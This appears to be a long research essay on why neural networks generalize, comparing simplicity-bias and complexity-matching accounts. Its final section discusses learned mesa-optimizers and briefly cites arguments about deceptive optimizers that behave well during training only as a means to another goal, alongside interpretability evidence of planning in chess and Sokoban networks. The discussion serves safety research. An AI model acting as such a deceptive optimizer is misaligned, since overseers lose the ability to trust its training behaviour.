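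This is some evidence that the benefit survives an increase in depth, and the baseline was strong, as many contributors had already optimized it for this dataset. But the largest model here has about a thousandth as many weights as the largest GPT-3, and the comparison didn't vary the amount of training text. We don't yet know whether a better activation function would still help a full-sized language model.

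### Do token embeddings supply the complexity?

Transformers may cope with complicated data because of their first step, in which a table called the embedding replaces each token with a list of numbers. Training can set these numbers freely, so two tokens that look alike can have completely different lists. In their 2025 study, Teney and colleagues compared this table to the separate learned curves that helped networks with tabular data. They conjectured that transformers are so flexible because they apply "a simplicity bias on an initial mapping of arbitrary complexity."

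In modular addition, for example, an embedding can make the layers' task much simpler by placing the numbers around a circle, as in the clock method that Huang and Li described. The layers then only need to combine angles.

The main evidence comes from *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024), which trained only the embeddings and the output table and left all the layers in between with their random weights. With two layers and a width of 1,024, these networks reached 100% accuracy on modular addition, ten-digit addition, finding an item in a list and checking whether parentheses balance. On modular addition, the embeddings formed circles.

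Training only the input embeddings wasn't enough, though. It gave 1.2% test accuracy on modular addition, and training only the output table gave 0.4%. The random layers also had to be wide. At a width of 16, accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 97.2% when all the weights were trained.

Embedding-only training did much worse when the networks had to store many unrelated facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random answer to each pair of numbers from 1 to 512. A fully trained transformer memorized 80.5% of the answers, and one with random layers memorized 4.5%. The transformer with random layers had fewer adjustable weights, but it also stored only a seventh as much information in each. Training can give each token an arbitrary embedding, but each answer here depended on a pair of tokens, so the layers had to produce it.

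Language also depends on combinations of words. On TinyStories, the random-layer transformer had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for a fully trained one. A fully trained network with a width of 32 did about as well as the random-layer transformer with a fourteenth as many adjustable weights. The random-layer transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense together.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the idea that inputs can strongly affect what a model computes. It proves that, for a certain class of transformers, a model with almost any random weights can carry out a standard method of estimating a function from examples, given a suitable list of input vectors. The proof shows that such inputs exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

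None of this tests the conjecture directly, because real transformers train their layers as well. The results on character-level text come closer. A model that reads characters has a much smaller embedding table, so its layers have to compute more of the function themselves. Teney and colleagues propose that this is why tuned activation functions helped more on character-level text. But the difference was small, and character-level text also differs in other ways, such as needing longer sequences for the same passage. A stronger test would vary the size or freedom of the embeddings and measure the complexity of what the layers compute.

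### Functions that depend on every token

Goldblum and colleagues concede that transformers are limited as general learners because they do a fixed amount of computation for each token, so there are short programs they can't run. By contrast, transformers can compute parity but have difficulty learning it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this difficulty using average sensitivity, which Peters and colleagues also used. For $n$ input bits, parity has a sensitivity of $n$, because flipping any bit changes the answer. A majority vote has a sensitivity of around $\sqrt n$, and a function that copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

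Attention averages over positions, so changing one token out of $n$ usually changes the result by only about $1/n$. To compute parity, the network has to magnify this small difference until it reverses the output. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalization, which magnifies differences when the values in a layer are nearly equal. Either way, small errors in the weights also have large effects.

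Hahn and Rofin proved a lower limit on these effects. Take a transformer that outputs −1 or 1 and change all its weights very slightly in a random direction. If the network is wide and the input is long enough, the average squared change in its output is at least about

$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}$$

For parity this is 1, the same squared error as a network that always outputs 0, so weights that compute parity have almost no working solutions around them. For majority it is around $1/\sqrt n$, which approaches zero for long inputs, so the theorem predicts no such difficulty. The result also explains why random, untrained transformers had lower sensitivity than random recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022).

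In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, small changes to the weights did far more damage to transformers that had learned parity than to those that had learned the other functions, and the damage grew with input length. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on some of the input-output pairs of random ten-bit functions. The learned functions were less sensitive than the targets, and least sensitive when training data were scarcest, which agrees with the ladder account.

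The theory has several gaps. It applies to very long inputs, and it describes the solutions without proving how training behaves. Paren's transformers, for instance, learned the parity of half of 18 bits given enough data and time. The theorem also covers transformers in which every position can read the whole input, while most language models let each position read only earlier ones. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer with that restriction that can compute parity, but this doesn't show that it would learn parity easily.

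Hahn and Rofin's remedy is to let the model write down intermediate steps. To find the parity of 1011, it can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, giving 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays low no matter how long the input is. Transformers trained this way remained robust to small weight changes even with inputs of around 300 bits. A model with a preference for simple functions can therefore compute a complex one through a series of simple steps. This gives language models a third option besides more data and a different architecture.

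Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) quantify the benefit of writing out intermediate steps in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. They write each target as a sum of parities over small groups of bits and derive an upper bound on the error that increases with the size and number of the groups. For parity itself, the bound grows exponentially with the number of bits if the model answers directly, but only linearly if it writes out the steps.

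Their guarantee assumes that training finds a solution at least as robust as one they built by hand, with weights at least as small. In their tests, trained networks easily met this condition. But for a sum of ten two-bit parities over 20 bits, the purely theoretical guarantee needed about two billion examples to become informative, although only about a million different inputs exist. Estimating one of the guarantee's terms by experiment reduced this to 8,192 examples.

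## Do the two accounts contradict each other?

Specifying which measure of complexity each account uses resolves much of the apparent conflict between simplicity preference and complexity matching. A function's complexity depends on how it is computed. For example, parity is hard for transformers to learn when they must answer immediately, but much easier when they can write out intermediate steps.

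### Simple in which language?

The table compares three lists of 64 zeros and ones. The waves column shows how many frequencies are needed to build each list, apart from a constant.

| Outputs on 64 points | Fourier complexity | Switches | Waves | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 zeros, then 32 ones | 7.5 | 1 | 16 | very short |
| A typical random string | about 16 | about 32 | about 32 | about 64 bits |
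| 01, repeated 32 times | 32 | 63 | 1 | very short |

A random string has a medium average frequency, because slow and fast waves contribute about equally, but it almost never has a short description. Fewer than one in 1,000 random strings can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there aren't enough short programs for the rest.

In a language whose only instruction is "switch here", the single step takes one instruction and the alternating list takes 63. In a language whose only instruction is "add a wave", the step takes 16 and the alternating list takes one, and neither language is more correct than the other.

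The modular sums that ReLU networks failed to learn resemble the alternating list. Changing the modulus from 10 to 4 multiplies the target's frequency by 2.5 but changes only one number in the program that computes it. Paren describes networks with specialised activation functions as biased toward complexity. A defender of simplicity preference can reply that a sine network also prefers simple functions, if simplicity is measured by how easily a function can be described using waves.

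How simple a function is for a network also depends on the form of the input. Mingard and colleagues note that random networks compute the function 0101… far more often than the average function with equally many zeros and ones. Their networks receive each position as a row of binary digits, so they can compute this function by copying the last digit. A network that received the position as a single number would have to switch its output between 0 and 1 at every step.

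### Does the reply hold up?

One objection is that in the random networks Teney and colleagues measured, high-frequency outputs were also hard to compress. This rules out the claim that sine networks with large weights mostly compute functions with short descriptions, at least when description length is measured by Lempel-Ziv compression.

The average complexity of random networks settles little about periodic targets, though, because it doesn't reveal how probable such a target is compared with all the other functions that fit the same training data. Two measures can agree on nearly every random network and still disagree completely about periodic functions, as long as random networks rarely compute one, and generalization depends on such rare functions.

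A more serious problem is that the reply works for any network, since every prior $P$ is a simplicity preference in some language. As *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out, the language only has to give each function $f$ a code of about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits. If a badly designed network computed one particular random string half the time, that string would get a code of one bit.

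The usual defence is that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. But *Solomonoff induction* stresses that for a given sequence, the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large. The Boolean targets in earlier experiments have only 128 outputs, so a translator of a few hundred bits would outweigh any difference in program length between two targets.

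The reply is fair only if the language is fixed before the target is examined or is counted as part of the description. Sine meets this condition for modular sums because it takes a few bits to specify and works for every modulus.

Tables are a harder case for this reply. It covers irregularity that has a short description, such as a jump between Friday and Saturday. But the best networks on tabular data used a separate learned curve for each column, with about 50 adjustable heights per curve. At eight bits per height, the curves for 20 columns take 8,000 bits, nearly as many as the 10,000 bits that 10,000 yes/no labels can contain at most. The curves have a short description only if they are simple, for example flat with one jump. If a column lists 200 postcodes and each has its own unrelated effect on the outcome, no short rule in any ordinary description language captures those effects.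 A network can still learn them from many rows per postcode, and it will probably need fewer rows if it isn't biased toward similar effects for neighbouring codes. Nobody has established how much of the irregularity in real tables is of this kind.

One can also derive the language from the architecture. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work proposing that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data, when programs are written in RASP, a programming language made for transformers. On that view, a transformer generalizes when the target has a short RASP program, and another architecture generalizes when the target has a short program in that architecture's own language. This is both a simplicity preference and a kind of matching between architecture and target.

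### How a simplicity preference can match the target's complexity

The two accounts are also compatible in networks with small starting weights, where Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat prior over levels of complexity. With such a prior, the data determine which level of complexity the network learns.

This invented example has four levels and a target on level 60. The second column gives the error rate $\epsilon$ of the best functions on each level. A level's share after $m$ examples is proportional to its prior weight times $(1-\epsilon)^m$, as in Mingard and colleagues' approximation.

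| Complexity | Lowest error | Equal weights, 10 examples | Equal weights, 100 examples | Weights rising as $2^{K/2}$, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 5% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 40 | 10% | 15% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 60 | 0% | 44% | 88% | 0.7% |
| 80 | 2% | 36% | 12% | 99.3% |

With equal weights, the learner ends up at the target's complexity even though its architecture does not favour that level. If the target were on level 40, it would usually end up there instead. With rising weights, the learner overshoots until it has seen about 340 examples, after which level 60 overtakes level 80.

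Both accounts can predict that a trained network's complexity will match the target's, so a match is not in itself evidence for complexity matching. The accounts differ on what causes the match. In Teney and colleagues' formula, $C(f^*) = g(c)$, the complexity after training depends on the architecture and not on the target, whereas in the table it depends on both.

The measurements conflict. Teney and colleagues report that almost all random networks of a given architecture have the same complexity, $c$, while Mingard and colleagues report that random networks with small weights spread almost evenly over the whole range of complexity, with no single typical level. The choice of scale may partly explain the conflict. Teney and colleagues extended their scale to include networks whose outputs look like static, and differences among ReLU networks would look small on it. They also scored continuous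 outputs for two-number inputs, whereas Mingard and colleagues reduced each output to 0 or 1. I know of no study that measured the same networks both ways.

### What both accounts share

Neither account needs the word "complexity" to state its central claim. What matters is $P(S)$, the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training data, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood. With $m$ examples and an error of $\epsilon$ on new data, Valle Pérez and colleagues' guarantee is roughly

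$$P(S) \lesssim e^{-m\epsilon}, \quad \text{or} \quad \epsilon \lesssim \frac{\ln (1/P(S))}{m}$$

If a random network fits all $m$ training examples with a probability $P(S)$ above $e^{-m\epsilon}$, most of the networks that fit must have an error below $\epsilon$. With 1,000 examples, this limits the error to about 5% when $P(S)$ is $e^{-50}$ and about 30% when it is $e^{-300}$. A prior that gives every yes/no function the same probability has a $P(S)$ of $2^{-1000}$, or about $e^{-693}$, so the limit is about 69%, which is worse than guessing.

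A preference for simple functions raises $P(S)$ when the target is simple, and an activation function suited to a complex target raises $P(S)$ for that target. Pakman and colleagues similarly treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a competing explanation.

The proof covers learners that sample from the prior, but *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reports that the bound also predicts how the error of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent falls as the amount of training data grows. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), however, finds only a limited connection between marginal likelihood and how well networks generalize, while acknowledging that a higher marginal likelihood gives a stronger guarantee.

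One reason is that $P(S)$ includes the learner's early mistakes. It equals the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose learner A gives each of the first 100 labels a probability of 50% and each of the next 900 a probability of 99%. Learner B gives every label a probability of 95% from the start. The bound is 7.8% for A and 5.1% for B, even though A's error on the next example is 1% and B's is 5%. Comparing architectures by $P(S)$ can therefore favour the wrong one, especially if one starts badly and learns fast.

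### A sharper form of matching

For one class of learners, matching can be defined without a single complexity score. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, studied kernel methods, which predict the output for a new input from the training examples most similar to it, using a formula for similarity called the kernel. Extremely wide neural networks behave like kernel methods when trained in certain ways.

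A kernel and a distribution of inputs together determine a ranked list of patterns $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, with strengths $\eta_1 \ge \eta_2 \ge \dots$ For many common kernels, the strongest patterns vary slowly. Any target the kernel can express is a sum of these patterns in amounts $a_1, a_2, \dots$ The alignment between task and model is the share of the target that lies in the first $\rho$ patterns:

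$$A(\rho) = \frac{a_1^2 + \dots + a_\rho^2}{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots}$$

If the labels contain no noise, the fraction of pattern $\rho$ that remains as error after $n$ examples is

$$E_\rho = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + n\eta_\rho}\right)^2$$

The numbers $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ depend on the kernel and the amount of data, but not on the target. Apart from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which all patterns share, a pattern with $n\eta_\rho = 9\kappa$ has 1% of its error left, while one with $n\eta_\rho = \kappa/9$ has 81% left. Therefore, if one target has a larger share than another in the first $\rho$ patterns for every $\rho$, its relative error is lower for every amount of data.

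Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, with the kernel of a very wide two-layer network. Telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The strengths $\eta_\rho$ were very similar for the two tasks, but $A(\rho)$ rose faster for 0s and 1s. The predicted error curves closely matched the measured ones. With another kernel, the theory also predicted the errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which again had similar strengths but very different alignments.

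This theory contains both accounts as special cases. If the kernel ranks slowly varying patterns first, it has a preference for simplicity, and simple targets need the least data. But a kernel can rank any pattern first. The kernel $\cos k(x - x')$ contains only waves of frequency $k$, so it can learn only those waves, and it can learn any of them from two well-placed points, however large $k$ is.

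The theory also explains why a high level of complexity isn't enough. Suppose a kernel gives equal strength to $N$ patterns and none to the rest. For a noise-free target made of these patterns, the fraction of the error that remains after $n$ examples is $1 - n/N$. With 40% as many examples as patterns, 60% of the error remains. This fits the result from Teney and colleagues, whose network without a preferred frequency failed when trained on 40% of a photograph's pixels. Its random functions were complex, but it had no preference for the particular one in the photograph.

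The main limitation is that a kernel stays fixed during training, while an ordinary network can develop new internal features. Researchers also need labelled data to calculate the alignment, but they can do so from a sample without training a network first.

### Can anyone measure the match beforehand?

Complexity matching risks becoming an empty claim on real data, because nobody knows the target's complexity or the function $g$. If researchers train many networks and take the complexity of the most accurate one as the target's, then the best network matches the target by definition.

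Two predictions hold even if $g$ is unknown, provided it is increasing and the same for all the networks compared. Suppose three networks have preferred complexities of 2, 5 and 9. The network at 5 can't generalize worst, because its complexity after training lies between those of the other two and so can't be the furthest from the target's. If the target becomes more complex, the network that generalizes best can't change to one with a lower preferred complexity.

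Gaussian networks on modular sums satisfied both predictions as researchers varied the factor $\alpha$. The predictions held less well in comparisons between activation functions, since some functions failed at every $\alpha$. The formula is therefore more credible for a single design with one adjustable setting than for architectures in general. A proper test on tables and photographs would estimate the best complexity on one group of architectures and then use it to predict the ranking of another group.

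### Why should the simple function be the right one?

Simplicity preference has a different gap. Even if networks prefer simple functions, that preference explains their success only if the true functions tend to be simple.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows why this needs an argument. Among all the functions that fit the examples, every possible output is equally common on an unseen input, whether there are two possible outputs or more. So if all functions are equally likely, no method of prediction can beat chance.

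*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19. A function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does it do to 0? Most people would guess $f(x) = x$, which gives 0. But

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits equally well and gives 9. The straight lines modulo 19 form a family of only 361 functions, so a classical guarantee applies to a learner that restricts itself to them. The cubics of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$ also number 361. They include the second function, and the guarantee for them is just as strong. It warns against large families but doesn't say which small family contains the truth.

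Past success doesn't by itself show that a learner will solve the next problem, because the same counting argument applies if you treat each solved problem as an example and the next problem as an unseen input. The paper extends this argument to evolution with an imaginary population in which every possible function from inputs to outputs is equally common. Creatures survive each day only if they give the right output. After three days, the survivors have the right answers for three inputs, but only one in 19 of them survives a new input. Natural selection can't produce a useful bias unless the original population was already uneven.

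Some researchers look to Solomonoff induction to justify a preference for simplicity. This idealized method averages the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. If a predictor has weight $w$ in the average, the average's total loss on any sequence of data is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than that predictor's. For a weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most ten bits.

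The paper *Solomonoff induction* argues that this guarantee has little to do with simplicity. It holds for any weights, as long as every predictor gets a positive weight. Even if long programs got more weight than short ones for the first billion programs on the list, the average would still eventually catch up with any predictor. The weights on an infinite list must eventually shrink because they add up to at most 1, but the theorem doesn't require the list to start with programs we would call simple.

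No real learner can have the full guarantee. For any predictor that a computer can run, you can construct a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of 50% or less. A fairly short program can generate this sequence, since it needs only the predictor's own code and a few more lines. Every trainable network therefore has targets with short descriptions that it will never learn to predict. According to the paper, Mingard and colleagues' finding may be a significant discovery about one particular bias, but the comparison with Solomonoff's method adds nothing.

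*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* defends the method by replacing the preference for absolute simplicity with a preference for what is accessible, meaning short to specify for someone who already has certain information. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but the title is enough to specify it for a reader who owns a copy. The paper proves that another method can beat this kind of induction only to the extent that the other method's code already contains extra information about the data.

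On this view, a well-chosen activation function is information about the task, though it can be a very small amount. Naming one of eight activation functions takes three bits, so a learner that averaged eight networks with equal weights would lose at most three bits in total compared with the best of them. A ReLU network that can only guess on a fast modular sum loses about one bit on every new example. So ReLU networks are far from this ideal on such tasks, and any simplicity ordering they follow isn't based on program length. The same calculation suggests that a learner with several architectures to choose from could have a general preference for simplicity and still get most of the benefit of matching.

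Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to explain why simple functions might be the right ones, without endorsing any of them:

- The world itself is simple. They find this hard to believe as a general claim. The success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but then it can't also be the explanation of that success.
- People produce simple data through the way they classify, measure and select. This is plausible for a curated set of photographs, but less so for text that companies collect from the internet with little selection.
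- Simplicity is a good assumption only in certain fields, for reasons specific to each. They cite the finding that ReLU suits images better than tables as a reason to take this option seriously.

The last option is close to complexity matching and fits the experiments best, but neither provides a single explanation for all tasks. To explain why ReLU networks do well on so many problems, Teney and colleagues also have to assume that simple patterns are common in real data. They add that researchers kept the components that worked, which would explain how the bias got into the architectures, but not why it should suit new problems.

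### What is left to disagree about

Both accounts are compatible with the idea that a network generalizes when its prior favours the target over the other functions that fit the training data. They differ on whether a network's typical complexity before training helps to predict generalization, and on whether more data can make up for a poor match.

Modular sums could be adapted to test both points. The label would depend only on the sum of the inputs, so each target would be a list of zeros and ones with one entry per possible sum. Some lists would switch between zero and one rarely, some often and at regular intervals, and others equally often but at random places. Many inputs have the same sum, so a network could learn even the irregular lists from enough examples. Researchers would train ReLU networks, and sine and Gaussian networks with different values of $\alpha$, on training sets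 ranging from very small to very large. They would count only networks that fit their training data and repeat the runs with different optimizers and much longer training.

| Target | ReLU, if simple means a short program | ReLU, if simple means few switches | Complexity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few switches | Needs little data | Needs little data | Low α is best |
| Many regular switches | Needs little data | Needs much more data | High α is best |
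| Many irregular switches | Needs much more data | Needs much more data | High α is best |

The irregular lists would show whether the level of complexity matters in itself. If a high $\alpha$ helps as much on them as on the regular lists, the level matters, as complexity matching predicts. If it helps only on the regular lists, the benefit comes from a preference for waves, and alignment is the better description. The regular lists would also test the ladder account. If ReLU networks eventually learn these lists as the training set grows, the account holds, and the number of extra examples they need measures the effect of the poor match. If the networks fit larger and larger training sets but still fail on new inputs, even with other optimizers and longer training, more data doesn't solve the problem.

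## Does either account make learned internal optimizers likely?

A learned optimizer (or mesa-optimizer) is a trained network that searches among options for those that score well on some internal objective. For example, a network that is given a map of a maze and must output a route to the exit is a learned optimizer if it generates several routes internally, compares their lengths and outputs the shortest. If it has instead stored the right turns for every maze, it isn't one, even though its routes are just as good. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behaviour. By this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle, because only its designer did any searching.

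Learned optimizers matter for safety because programmers choose the training objective but not the objective the network uses internally. A simplicity preference favours them only where the architecture can implement search compactly. Complexity matching, as researchers have measured it, gives almost no reason to expect them or to rule them out.

### Why a simplicity preference might favour search

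Hubinger and colleagues' main argument is that a short search program can replace a much longer list of stored solutions. A route through a maze with 5,000 two-way junctions can take 5,000 bits to store. A path-finding program that takes 2,000 bits would be shorter than that single route. Routes for 100 such mazes would take up to 500,000 bits, while the program would still take 2,000. A training method that prefers short descriptions might therefore find a network that can solve any maze, even after training on only one. Chess and Go are similar because one general strategy, tree search, works in all of their many positions. Search would not help with random labels because they have no structure to exploit.

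Their other argument doesn't depend on simplicity. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, and the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$ bits. Training must divide the remaining bits among all the situations, but the network can apply its own search in full to whichever one it meets. Each situation therefore gets

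$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

With the invented values $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, the best amount of internal search rises with the variety of the environment:

| Kinds of situation | Best $x$ | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes that training finds the best $x$. But if the model is roughly right, a varied environment favours learned optimizers under either account of generalization.

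They also list factors that work against learned optimizers. Search repeats its work for every input, so a penalty on running time favours rules that training has worked out in advance. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and a half-built search procedure may bring no benefit, so training may never reach a complete one. A model whose architecture makes it learn a separate answer for each input can never be an optimizer. Biological evolution selects on DNA, which has to describe the brain compactly, but gradient descent sets each weight directly and so has no such bottleneck.

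Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can't be a learned optimizer, which might suggest penalizing running time strongly to rule such optimizers out. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that this penalty isn't a safe way to prevent deceptive optimizers, which behave well in training only as a means to some other goal, because a fast network may still have learned how to learn. According to a comment under another forum post, the argument is conditional on search being the smallest circuit for some task, in which case one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

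### The exchange between lukemarks and Bushnaq

In the LessWrong exchange about *Neural Redshift*, lukemarks agreed that a simplicity preference favours learned optimizers but thought that complexity matching might not. If the training set doesn't describe an optimizer, lukemarks reasoned, an optimizer is unlikely to be similar to the training set in complexity.

Bushnaq replied that the paper changed almost nothing. In Bushnaq's view, network training must already favour some kind of algorithmic simplicity, "because otherwise it wouldn't work", so researchers already had reason to expect it to produce general algorithms, including learned optimizers, rather than memorized answers. This argument didn't depend on whether the preference came from the architecture or the training method. Bushnaq also questioned what "similar complexity" meant, arguing that a training set usually takes far more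 bits to write down than many optimizers do, which would favour optimizers if it were relevant at all.

Bushnaq's reply shows at most that a general algorithm should be favored over a memorized table, and many general algorithms don't search. For example, a network that adds numbers modulo 113 with sines and cosines is also far shorter than its training set, but it doesn't compare options. Expecting an optimizer also requires assuming that search is shorter than every other rule that fits the data. The partial preference for fast programs that Bushnaq described weakens the case for an optimizer, because search is often slow.

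### What is it that has the complexity?

Both sides compared an optimizer with the training set, but complexity matching concerns the target function, which can be far simpler than the training set. The complexity measures in the matching experiments also depend only on a function's inputs and outputs. A network that solves every 10-by-10 maze by search and one that has stored all the answers would produce identical outputs, so they would get the same score on each of these measures. If the task is to find shortest routes, both would match the target perfectly.

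The argument by lukemarks therefore fails for the kind of complexity that Teney and colleagues measured. A learned optimizer that performs a task well gives nearly the same outputs as the target function, so it has nearly the same complexity, even if the task has nothing to do with optimization. The argument could still work for the complexity of the program inside the network, but the matching experiments provide no evidence about that.

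Matching may have an indirect effect by influencing which networks can learn tasks where search is useful. The output of a search often changes sharply when the input changes slightly. For example, closing one corridor in a maze can change the whole route, including the first turn. An architecture biased toward smooth functions would be a poor match for such a target. However, this doesn't bear on whether networks that learn these tasks do so by searching.

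Counting weight settings can help predict how a network computes its function, because compact implementations leave more weights free and so fill more of the weight space. Suppose each weight has 16 possible values, and a lookup table fixes 1,000 weights while a search procedure for the same function fixes 400. The search procedure then has $16^{600}$ times as many weight settings, so a network drawn at random from those that compute this function would almost certainly use search.

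This is the strongest argument for a link between simplicity preference and learned optimizers, but its numbers are invented. The sampling experiments recorded which functions random networks computed, not how they computed them. Nobody has measured how much of weight space is occupied by networks that run a search, compared with networks that produce the same outputs in other ways.

### When is search compact?

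A programmer can write a search as a short loop that repeats a few instructions. A plain feed-forward network has no loop, since it uses each weight once per pass. If a search needs ten steps, the network needs ten copies of the step. In the example above, the number of fixed weights rises from 400 to 4,000, and the lookup table now has $16^{3000}$ times as many settings as the search. Training must also find each copy separately.

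Transformers are only partly different. They apply the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so a layer can't feed its result back into itself within one pass. Recurrent networks can, and Hubinger and colleagues expected them to be more likely to learn optimizers. A language model also gets a loop when it writes out intermediate steps, because each new token becomes part of the next input. The objection therefore applies to search inside a single pass, but not to search through written reasoning.

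*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives a broader version of this objection. Short programs can be extremely slow. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it is in order. Deep learning fixes the amount of computation in advance, for example at 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each, and optimizes the weights to perform as well as possible within that limit. Computation used to compare candidates can't be used for a better direct rule. The post accepts that on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, a direct rule has no advantage and a simplicity preference could be decisive.

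The discussion under the post revealed a disagreement about the word "search". The post's author meant a process that evaluates many candidates before returning the best. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, meant any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves systems of linear equations without trying any candidates, so it counts as search only under Wentworth's definition. The compression argument is more convincing for general problem-solving methods, because generality saves space, but such a method may never compare options. Another commenter added that most short programs that produce a given behaviour aren't coherent optimizers.

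What counts as short also depends on the architecture, as it did for waves and switches. A convolutional network needs to store a rule for extending a path by one square only once, because it reuses its filters across the grid. A fully connected network needs a separate copy for each square, or 64 copies on an 8-by-8 grid. If the convolutional network is also recurrent, it can apply the same copy repeatedly. Path-finding by search is then about as compact as it can be in any common design, and these networks have provided the clearest evidence of learned planning.

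### Look-ahead in chess networks

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with an external tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the external search and studied the part of the network that proposes moves. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

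The best line of play in each puzzle consists of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which Jenner and colleagues call the third move. They replaced the network's internal values at one square with values from a slightly altered position, then recorded how much less the network favoured the correct first move. In the tenth layer, changing the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. They also found an attention component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple classifier predicted the third move from the network's internal values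 with 92% accuracy.

The network therefore uses information about a future move when it chooses the present one. This alone isn't search as Hubinger and colleagues define it. The experiments followed one known line of play in each puzzle, so they don't show that the network compares several lines and chooses the best.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They worked out which move the same network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97.0% of cases this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the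 chosen one. The late layers tended to replace sacrifices and checks with quiet, safe moves. When the researchers adjusted the internal values to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. An optimizer that chose moves by its own estimate of winning wouldn't make these mistakes, so look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on the network's moves.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to showing a comparison between options. Lin and colleagues approximated every layer of another Leela network with more interpretable units, then traced which units raised or lowered the probability of each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. In one position, the network gave a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that would checkmate at once and 35.8% to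 a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to an overemphasis on defence around one pawn.

Some separation between moves follows from the network's design, because its final layer computes a score for each move from its starting and landing squares. Parallel pathways could still evaluate several moves at once, but that doesn't require the network to explore what would happen after each one.

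*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) provides some behavioural evidence that a transformer trained to imitate moves does not perform full search. The transformer played legal and often sensible moves in unfamiliar positions, but it adapted its strategy to the variants Chess960 and Horde less well than programs with explicit search. The gap on Chess960 was much smaller against human players.

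### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a grid of walls onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game only from rewards, with no built-in simulator. The agent's network has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move.

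They trained simple classifiers to read two things from the internal values at each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Together these predictions form a plan for the whole level. The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route proved impossible. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five turns before moving.

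To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They then added values to the network that marked the short route as unused and pointed toward the long one. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent solved the level by the long route, with the results for random changes of similar size in brackets:

| Planned route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
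|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6 (33.7) | 90.1 (29.8) | 98.8 (27.8) |
| A box's route | 56.2 (31.5) | 72.7 (30.9) | 80.6 (4.1) |

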